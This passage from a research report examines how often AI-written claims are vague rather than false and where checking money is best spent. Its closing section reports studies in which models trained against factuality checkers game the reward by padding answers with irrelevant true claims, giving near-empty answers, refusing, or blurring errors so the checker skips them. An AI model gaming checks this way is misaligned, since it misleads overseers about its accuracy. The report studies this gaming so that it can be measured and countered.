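| What is likely but not stated | −0.56 | "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth", where the passage says that most adults have four |
| Presupposition | −0.38 | A passage about recovering cannons from a ship takes for granted that the ship was real |
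| Implicature (what a text suggests without stating) | −0.30 | A passage puts a turtle's winter quarters in ponds and lakes, and the claim is that it can live in the ocean |
| Coreference (whether two phrases mean the same thing) | −0.30 | Whether "the series finale" belongs to season 9 |

Vagueness is associated with the largest drop, but underspecification is associated with nearly as large a drop, so readers can't tell from a low score which of them caused it. Glockner and colleagues also use "vagueness" more broadly than this report does. In the example about coins, the dispute is over whether "can" means "is able to" or "is legally allowed to". Of the seven people who judged that claim, one marked it supported, two refuted and four neutral. In this report's terms the claim is ambiguous, and a checker could look into each reading separately. The wisdom teeth example does involve a vague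 word, "rare", but the passage gives no figure for how many people have six, so the annotators lacked evidence whatever they meant by "rare".

These figures don't show how common vague claims are, because the researchers chose the 384 pairs to cover both ordinary and unusual combinations of verdicts. All the factors together explain only about 37 per cent of the variation in agreement.

Carelessness probably explains some of the rest. Glockner and colleagues reviewed a sample of the crowd workers' tasks and found that about 3.2 per cent broke the instructions in ways that were not differences of opinion. If every such mistake changed a verdict, mistakes would change the verdict of at least one of two checkers on about 6 per cent of claims, and of at least one of five on about 15 per cent. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers reviewed more work from people who made more mistakes.

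The crowd workers could flag a verdict as uncertain. Where at least five people had judged a pair and none of them raised a flag, alpha was 0.55, and where somebody did, it was 0.21. People often know when a reasonable colleague might disagree, so asking them is useful for measurement.

### Five models and four undefined labels

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), a study from the fact-checking company Lenz, tried the shortcut with AI models as the checkers. Five models each had to label 1,000 user-submitted claims "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False", without explanation. All five chose the same label for only 328 claims. Of these, 324 were labelled "True" or "False", four "Misleading" and none "Mostly True".

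Models may disagree about a claim because the labels overlap, so their disagreement doesn't establish that two thirds of the claims people want checked are too vague to settle. Readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected in the thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks* that Jordanov had never defined the labels. The programmer Simon Willison pointed to a claim that incomplete forms are "among the most common reasons" for refusing an Egyptian visa. The models split between "True" and "Mostly True", which he thought amounted to the same answer. Another reader noted that a statement can be both misleading and true, so a claim can fit two labels and divide the models even if they agree about the facts.

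The models also had no label for claims they lacked the evidence to judge. Willison's best example was a claim that Ukraine had carried out a drone attack on Moscow on 18 May 2026. Three of the five models could not search the web, so they had to guess. Jordanov, posting as kostaj, replied that he had tried an "Abstain" option but dropped it because some models used it so often that they seemed to be avoiding hard questions. Without that option, the models had to give these claims one of the other four labels, where disagreement caused by missing evidence looks the same as disagreement over wording.

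In August, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) published a revised version of *Beyond Benchmarks* with new claims and five new models, all with web search, and added a short definition for each of the five labels. The models agreed on 365 of 997 claims, again nearly always on "True" (273) or "False" (75). They differed by a single step, such as "True" against "Mostly True", on 400. On only 34 did one model answer "True" and another "False". Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions. So much changed at once that nobody can tell what difference the definitions made. The definitions are vague too, since a "Mostly True" claim is "largely accurate with minor caveats or omissions".

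Jordanov and colleagues offer two explanations for why the models disagree more about claims in the middle of the scale. Claims with a well-established answer may be easier to judge, or the models may disagree about where one label ends and the next begins. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has checked the claims by hand.

The paper lists the 20 claims that divided the models most. Three or four seem to depend on a word of degree, such as "limited" in the claim that academics have given "limited attention" to FIFA's rules for judging World Cup bids. Most appear to need a better search. For example, one is about whether a published dataset contains a field with a certain name, which anyone could check by downloading it. Another, "Chickens existed before chicken eggs existed", is ambiguous because a chicken egg may be one that a chicken laid or one that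 a chicken hatched from. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreements may be due to chance and would vanish or reverse on a second run.

### Labels that treat opinions as errors

Programs that score chatbots for accuracy usually split an answer into claims and count a claim as a hallucination if the source document doesn't support it. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) object in *VISTA* that this rule treats opinions and admissions of ignorance as falsehoods. They had three linguistics students sort 888 claims from chatbot conversations by comparing them with the documents behind the answers.

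| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported by the document | 418 |
| Could be factual, but the document lacks the evidence | 213 |
| Subjective or personal, such as a speaker's favourite painter | 227 |
| Admits not knowing | 22 |
| Contradicted | 8 |

Under the older rule, 470 of the 888 claims would count as hallucinations. But the documents contradicted only eight, even though Lewis and colleagues had added some conversations because they expected to find contradictions in them. The students agreed well (alpha was 0.83), so people can reliably tell an opinion from an unsupported fact if the labels distinguish the two.

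Earlier datasets also made the opposite mistake. The students' verdicts differed from the original ones on about 60 of the chatbot's turns, or about a quarter. In 52 of these, the students found unverifiable material in a turn that the original annotators had passed. They found unsupported or contradicted claims in 34 of the 52 and only subjective or uncertain remarks in the other 18. So at least 18 of the disagreements were about how to classify a subjective or uncertain remark.

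Some claims are hard to check for reasons other than vagueness. "My favourite painter is Monet" contains no word with an unclear boundary, but if checkers had no other category for it, they would count it as borderline and inflate the estimated share of borderline claims.

### A protocol for finding borderline claims

A better estimate takes three steps.

1. **Sample by stakes.** Someone who hasn't seen any verdicts goes through real AI output and marks the high-stakes claims. The sample is a random draw from these claims, ideally one per document, since claims in the same document tend to share faults. (Court records won't do, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught.) The wording must stay as the system wrote it. A filter that removes unclear sentences removes what the study is trying to count.
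2. **Give two checkers the same evidence.** Somebody collects the sources in advance, and the checkers judge each claim separately. They can answer "true", "false", "the evidence doesn't settle it" or "opinion". The scale has no "mostly true". The checkers write down their reasons and note any claim on which a different but reasonable cut-off would reverse their verdict.
3. **Find the cause of each split.** A reviewer asks the four questions below in order and stops when one of them explains the disagreement.

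| Question | How to test it | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did one checker slip? | Show each checker the passage the other relied on, and see whether one withdraws | One overlooked a date in a table | The corrected verdict |
| Does the claim have a second reading? | Write out both readings and have both checkers judge each of them | Carson's "anyone" | Ambiguous |
| Is evidence missing? | Ask each checker what fact would change their mind, and whether the file contains it | The early check on DMX's vaccination | Unsettled for lack of evidence |
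| Did they use different cut-offs? | Have each checker state a cut-off, then have both judge the claim by each cut-off | "Among the most common reasons" for refusing a visa, when the reason ranks sixth | Borderline |

The order matters because a disagreement caused by a missing fact can look like one caused by a vague word. The experts' dispute over "most states" would probably stop at the question about evidence, since nobody had counted the states. The word can be the cause only if the checkers have the count and still disagree.

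Stating a cut-off should then end the dispute. If "among the most common" means the top five, a reason that ranks sixth fails, and both checkers can see that. If they still disagree after adopting the same cut-off, the reviewer was wrong about why they disagreed and should start again. For a phrase such as "stable enough to go home", the cut-off would be a short list of conditions rather than a number, and agreeing on the list might take longer than checking the patient against it.

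Only people who accept the cut-off will consider the visa claim settled. A traveller who counts the ten most common reasons will still call it true. So the claim remains borderline in the estimate, even though the checkers now agree on how to handle it.

### A worked example with 400 claims

Suppose a hospital group applies the protocol to 400 high-stakes claims from its AI system (all the numbers here are invented). The checkers agree that 312 are true, 28 are false, and 36 can't be settled on the evidence. They split on the other 24. On review, 9 of the splits turn out to be slips, and all 9 of those claims are true. Of the other 15, 4 can be read two ways and 11 are borderline.

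The borderline share is 11 out of 400, or 2.75 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 4.9 per cent. The same results also give several other percentages, each of which measures something different.

| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 of 400 | How often do two checkers disagree about a high-stakes claim? |
| 2.75% | 11 of 400 | How often does an unstated cut-off cause them to disagree? |
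| 46% | 11 of 24 | When they disagree, how often is an unstated cut-off the reason? |
| 28% | 11 of 39 | Of the claims that are false or borderline, what share are borderline? |
| 10.5% | 33 of 313, weighted by harm | How much of the harm from those 39 claims comes from borderline ones? |

The shortcut would give 6 per cent, more than twice the figure that the review supports. Someone who thinks vagueness is a pervasive barrier might quote 28 or 46 per cent and an opponent 2.75 per cent, and all three figures would be correct. The 28 and 46 per cent figures are much less precise because they rest on only 39 and 24 claims, and their intervals are about 17 to 44 per cent and 28 to 65 per cent respectively.

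Missing evidence is more than three times as common as vagueness here, at 36 claims to 11. If the hospital found better sources, it would be able to mark some of the 36 "true" or "false", and a few might turn out to be borderline once the facts were known.

### Weighting by harm

The 10.5 per cent figure assumes that an average false claim does 10 units of harm and an average borderline claim does 3. The borderline claim does less because it is roughly right, so someone who acts on it will often come to no harm. The 28 false claims then do 280 units of harm and the 11 borderline claims do 33, so borderline claims account for 33/313 of the total. Only the ratio between the two harm values affects this share.

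Nobody has measured these weights, so it makes sense to check how much the estimate depends on them. If each borderline claim has weight *w*, borderline claims account for 11*w* / (11*w* + 280) of the harm.

| Weight of a borderline claim (a false claim is 10) | Borderline share of the harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 25.5 | 50% |

Borderline claims would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as false ones, on average, to cause half the harm. That seems unlikely for claims that are nearly true. It is more likely for a system that states plain facts accurately but uses vague words for its conclusions.

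An average can also hide one claim that matters more than the rest. Suppose ten of the eleven borderline claims have a weight of 3, but the other, which decides whether a patient goes home, has a weight of 50. The borderline share of the harm then rises from 10.5 to 22 per cent. Where stakes vary this much, it would be better to weight each claim in the sample individually, before the checkers start, than to use one weight per category.

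The calculation leaves out the 36 claims that lack evidence and the 4 that can be read in two ways. If 12 of the 36 were false, for example, they would add 120 units of harm, and the borderline share would fall to 7.6 per cent.

### Borderline claims on which the checkers agree

The 2.75 per cent is better read as a minimum, because two checkers will sometimes give a borderline claim the same verdict, and the protocol then classifies it as clearly true or clearly false. If each checker accepts such claims half the time, independently of the other, they will disagree on only half of them. The 11 borderline claims found would then imply about 22 in the whole sample, or 5.5 per cent, with roughly a fifth of the harm.

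More checkers would reveal more of the borderline claims. On the same assumption, three checkers would split on 75 per cent of them and five on about 94 per cent. A method that takes less work is to keep two checkers and review the claims they agreed on but at least one marked as sensitive to the cut-off. These marks should be useful, because the crowd workers in the study by Glockner and colleagues were fairly good at spotting doubtful cases.

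The hospital could also estimate the share by planting borderline claims whose facts it knows, such as "most patients improved" when 104 of 200 did. If the checkers disagree on 12 of 20 planted claims, they catch about 60 per cent of borderline claims. Dividing the 11 real ones they caught by 0.6 gives an estimated total of about 18, or 4.6 per cent.

### Errors that no checker catches

The two checkers can also both accept a plainly false claim, such as an invented citation that neither looks up, and count it among the 312 "clearly true" claims.

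In the example, every slip was about a true claim, so no false claim was caught by only one checker. If the checkers miss false claims at random, this suggests that they miss very few, since each would otherwise sometimes miss one that the other caught. But if both skip the same step, they could miss the same false claims, and comparing their answers would not reveal it.

Planted errors can help estimate how many false claims both checkers accepted. Someone takes claims known to be true, makes them false, and mixes them into the real sample without telling the checkers which they are. Suppose the hospital plants 50, and both checkers reject 40 and accept the other 10, a catch rate of 80 per cent. If they are equally good at finding real errors, the 28 false claims they found in the real sample imply a total of about 35, so about 7 are still in the "clearly true" pile. With only 50 planted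 errors, the true catch rate could be from about 67 to 89 per cent, so the total number of false claims could be between about 32 and 42.

With 35 false claims instead of 28, borderline claims would fall from 28 to 24 per cent of the bad or doubtful ones, and their share of the harm would fall from 10.5 to 8.6 per cent. A study that counts only the errors its checkers notice will tend to overstate the importance of vagueness, while one that ignores lucky agreement will understate it.

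The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. When Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in legal briefs, their best agent found every invented case but only 83 per cent of the misrepresented ones. A hospital that planted only invented drug names would get a misleadingly high catch rate, which would be a poor guide to how often wrong doses or missed allergies are caught. It should therefore plant several kinds of error and calculate a catch rate for each. These rates would still not cover kinds of error that nobody had thought of.

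## Where checking effort should go

Each additional dollar spent on checking should go where it prevents the most expected harm. Different checks can be compared by multiplying the number of bad claims a check stops by the harm each claim would have done, then dividing by the cost of the check.

Suppose the AI system at the invented hospital group writes 10,000 high-stakes claims. If the sample's proportions hold, 700 are clearly false and 275 are borderline. If each false claim does 10 units of harm and each borderline claim does 3, the false claims would do 7,000 units of harm in total and the borderline claims 825.

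The table compares three ways to spend money on checking these claims. The prices and catch rates are illustrative, except for the $7.50, which is roughly what Niwa and colleagues paid for a human check in Japan.

| Check | Claims checked | Cost | Harm averted | Harm averted per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic look-up at $0.05 a claim, which catches 60% of the false claims | 10,000 | $500 | 4,200 | 8.4 |
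| Human check at $7.50 of everything the look-ups passed, which catches 80% of the remaining false claims | 9,580 | $71,850 | 2,240 | 0.031 |
| Expert panel at $60 a claim, which halves the harm of the borderline claims | 275 | $16,500 | 412.5 | 0.025 |

The look-ups avert 336 times as much harm per dollar as the panels, so they should come first. After that the choice is much closer, because people who check everything the look-ups passed do only slightly better than the panels.

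The estimate in the panel row is generous because it assumes that somebody already knows which 275 claims are borderline. If the panels had to read all 10,000 claims to find them, they would cost $600,000 and avert less than 0.001 units per dollar.

Five cents for a look-up may be too high. Labelling every claim in *MUCH* (2025), a test set for detecting false claims, cost about $50 in model calls. People would have needed about 100 hours at 350 claims an hour, which implies that there were about 35,000 claims and that the model calls cost about a seventh of a cent per claim. Searching for sources would add to that cost.

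### What would reverse the order

If only one number changes, it has to change a lot to put the panels ahead of the look-ups. A look-up would have to cost more than $16.80 a claim or catch only one of the 700 false claims, or a panel would have to cost less than 18 cents, or a borderline claim would have to do 100 times as much harm as a false one. If all four numbers were wrong in the look-ups' favour, each would have to be off by a factor of more than four.

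False alarms are a bigger threat to the calculation. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared two automatic checkers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search. One flagged 28.8 per cent as unsupported and the other 11.0 per cent, but only 8.7 per cent were flagged by both. If people reviewed every flag at $7.50 each, look-ups with those flag rates would cost between $8,750 and $22,100 instead of $500. They would avert between 0.48 and 0.19 units per dollar, still 8 to 19 times better than the panels.

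Deleting rejected claims without reviewing them would remove many true ones. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested VeriScore, a program that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and compares each with web search results. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected.

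The result of a look-up depends on its database, as *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues for legal citations, so running the same look-up twice adds little. *VStress* (2026) states the general rule that another checker is useful only if it adds information the earlier ones lacked. Looking up the remaining 9,580 claims in a second database would cost $479 and would beat the panels if it caught just two more false ones.

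Panels do much better on a few claims with very high stakes. If "the patient is stable enough to go home" carries 50 units of harm and a $60 panel halves that, the panel averts 0.42 units per dollar, about 13 times as much as the general human check.

### Weighting claims by importance

Most automatic scores count every claim equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long answer about the solar system that gets only the number of planets wrong, and so scores nearly as well as a correct answer.

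In one experiment, GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then made two altered copies of each answer, one without the most important fact and one with that fact wrong. On questions with a single right answer, the share of supported claims fell only from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent when the key fact was wrong. GPT-4o then labelled each claim vital, okay or less important for answering the question. The supported share of vital claims alone fell from 72.8 to 48.7 per cent.

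Neither score fell noticeably when the key fact was missing. As with the clinical notes, detecting omissions meant going back to the source, so the researchers checked the answers against a list of vital facts from the source documents. The answers covered 52 per cent of those facts before the alteration and 27 per cent after it.

Labels like these could make human checking much cheaper. The single-answer responses averaged about 22 claims, about four of them vital. At $7.50 a claim, checking only the vital ones would cost about $32 per answer instead of $168. The saving is smaller for open-ended requests such as biographies, where 11 of 29 claims were vital and it is less obvious which facts matter most.

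Checking a random selection of claims is a poor safeguard. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims a checker must examine for a pass to be reliable. Suppose half of all reports are clean, the other half contain two false claims each, and a report passes if the checker finds no false claims. For 80 per cent of passed reports to be clean, the checker must examine 5 claims in a 10-claim report but 40 in an 80-claim report. For 90 per cent, the numbers are 7 and 53. Checking a fixed number of claims per report therefore protects readers less as reports get longer.

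A claim's importance to the question can differ from the harm it could do, though, as the Japanese rumours showed. If an answer about a drug's purpose mentions the maximum dose in passing, a model could label the dose "less important". Wanner and colleagues also leave open where numerical weights should come from. They tried a version in which every claim counts for more than the one ranked below it, but thought that assumption too strong for most cases. A hospital would do better to have clinicians assign the weights.

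### Remedies short of a panel

Often the cheapest way to deal with a vague claim is to rewrite it so that an ordinary check can settle it.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the vague word with a count | Most patients improved | 104 of 200 patients improved |
| State the cut-off | Her blood pressure is well controlled | Her blood pressure was below 130/80 at her last three visits |
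| Quote the source | He is worried about the operation | He said, "I haven't slept since you booked it" |
| Mark the claim as a judgement | She is stable enough to go home | The ward doctor judged her stable enough to go home |

The first three rewrites leave a claim that a checker can compare with a record. For the fourth, such as a clinical note that repeats the doctor's word "stable", the checker only has to confirm that the doctor made that judgement.

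A claim can give a count only if somebody has made one, and nobody had for the claim about "most states". A stated cut-off helps most where checkers already disagree about where to draw the line, such as what counts as partial support. Most of the 29 disagreements between automatic labels and the human consensus on 300 claims in *Peerify* (2026), a test set of claims from peer reviews, were also about partial support.

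*FECT* (2025) shows why quotations help. Its annotators checked AI-written claims about customer service calls. They could agree on claims that the customer's messages implied, but often could not agree on claims about the customer's feelings or reasons. For example, one customer was happy with the coverage of a new plan and was also moving house. Some annotators accepted the claim that the customer chose the plan for its coverage, while others thought the move was a likelier reason. Quoting the customer in the summary would have avoided this disagreement.

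Suppose a program drafts each rewrite, a person approves it for $2, and the result averts a third of the harm. Rewriting the 275 borderline claims would cost $550 and avert 275 units of harm, or 0.5 per dollar. But the program can't identify which claims are borderline, so it would probably draft rewrites for clear claims too. If it drafted 2,000 rewrites in total, the harm averted per dollar would fall to 0.07, still nearly three times the figure for the panels.

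Sometimes a claim is more specific than the evidence supports, and the remedy is to make it more general. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built a program that either keeps each claim, replaces it with a more general one, or drops it. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not in which year, the program keeps Geneva and removes the year, which makes the claim more general but not vague.

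The evidence supported 92.3 per cent of the 11,705 claims in the original answers and 98.7 per cent of the 11,085 that remained after editing. The program kept 93.8 per cent of the original detail, counting a coarse claim as 0.6 of a specific one.

Their score gives 1 point for a supported specific claim, 0.6 for a supported coarse one, 0 for an omission and −1 for any unsupported claim. If a specific claim has probability *p* of being supported, its expected score is 2*p* − 1. A coarse version that is certain to be supported scores 0.6, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below 0.8. The researchers chose the value of 0.6, and a lower one would make the specific claim the better choice at lower values of *p*.

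### When most of the false claims are gone

Look-ups do not settle borderline claims, so as look-ups improve, borderline claims make up a larger share of the claims that remain unsettled. This seems to support the pervasive-barrier view.

| False claims caught | False claims left | Borderline share of the bad claims left | Total harm left | Borderline share of that harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 28% | 7,825 | 10.5% |
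| 60% | 280 | 50% | 3,625 | 23% |
| 90% | 70 | 80% | 1,525 | 54% |
| 99% | 7 | 98% | 895 | 92% |

Removing 90 per cent of the false claims cuts total harm by about 80 per cent, while the borderline claims do the same 825 units of harm as before. Anyone who studied only the errors that got past the checks would reasonably call vagueness the main problem, because borderline claims now make up four out of five of the remaining bad claims and do more than half of the remaining harm.

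The objection does change what to do next. With only 70 false claims left among 9,370, a general human check would cost about $70,000 and avert 560 units, or 0.008 per dollar. The panels still avert 0.025 per dollar. On these numbers, the panels become the better choice once look-ups catch more than about 68 per cent of the false claims, provided that somebody has identified the borderline claims.

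The table also leaves out the claims that nobody can settle on the evidence, which would number 900 at the sample's rate. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles written by language models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94 to 56 per cent, but the share found false stayed below 2 per cent. Most of the rest had no source to check them against, so a panel on the meaning of words would not help with them.

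The total could rise again if checking led systems to write more vaguely. The system would have to produce 2,100 extra borderline claims, or about one for every five claims it writes, to cancel the benefit of removing 630 false claims.

### Do systems trained to pass checks write more vaguely?

There is an obvious incentive to make vague claims, since they are safer to make, as Russell pointed out. They may also escape fact-checkers' attention. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures how hard AI-written misinformation is to verify, treats checkability as the first thing fact-checkers consider when deciding what to check.

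The incentive becomes direct when developers use a checker in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a high score, or reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used VeriScore this way on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The main part of the reward was *F* / (*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number of those that search results support.

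They expected a reward for precision alone to produce short or irrelevant answers, so they tested two safeguards. One added log(1 + *F*), with a small weight, to reward detail. The other added a bonus if a second model preferred the answer to one from the original model. These are averages over six test sets:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
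|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

When rewarded only for precision, the model added true statements that had little to do with the question instead of saying less. This may be partly because the score has a 1 in its denominator, so a single correct claim earns only 1/2, while 50 correct claims earn 50/51. Rewarding detail made the problem worse. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The preference bonus largely fixed the problem.

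Neither the precision term nor the detail term would stop a model from making its errors too vague to check. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, so a sentence too vague to verify doesn't count towards *T*. Suppose an answer has 30 claims, 20 of them supported. Its precision reward is 20/31, or 0.65. If the model rewrites the ten unsupported claims so vaguely that VeriScore skips them, the reward rises to 20/21, or 0.95, and the detail term stays the same. Only the second model's preference might count against the change.

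In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) come closest to observing this. They found that a model trained on a VeriScore reward drifted towards "high-level, trivially true statements". Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how helpful answers are, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They give examples of the drift but don't count how often it happened.

Their alternative was a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was wrong. The AlpacaEval score also held up, at 53.9. These results depended on a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the model earned its reward with very short answers. Vague sentences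 also tend to pass a contradiction test, since documents seldom contradict them.

Other researchers have added similar safeguards. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes rewards for detail and relevance that guard against overly short answers. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods of training for factuality, including Meta's, and compared them on one base model. None clearly beat the untrained model, apart from one small gain and an artefact of very short answers. The artefact came from a model that had learned to answer in a word or a sentence. Its biographies had the highest precision, but they contained 0.6 claims on average, against 27.6 from the untrained model. Another method collapsed into refusals when the researchers left out its preliminary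 training stage, so it behaved like a checker that never approves a false claim because it approves nothing.

Among the methods that still produced long biographies, 36 to 46 per cent of biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The run that reproduced Meta's method used only a tenth of the published training steps, so its failure to improve is weak evidence against the method.

A better checker reduces this kind of exploitation but does not end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak checker with one that agreed with a reference panel 92 per cent of the time. Even with the stronger checker, the trained model kept earning credit that the panel rejected. Rewards can also push a model the other way, towards confident claims it cannot support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied this in small models on code and school mathematics.

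In these studies, models give less information or stray from the question, but none of the studies counts borderline claims before and after training. A developer could count them with the protocol for borderline claims, and could add a score like the one Huang and colleagues used, which gives a coarse claim less credit than a specific one. A model that passed the checker by giving vaguer answers would then lose points for the missing detail.
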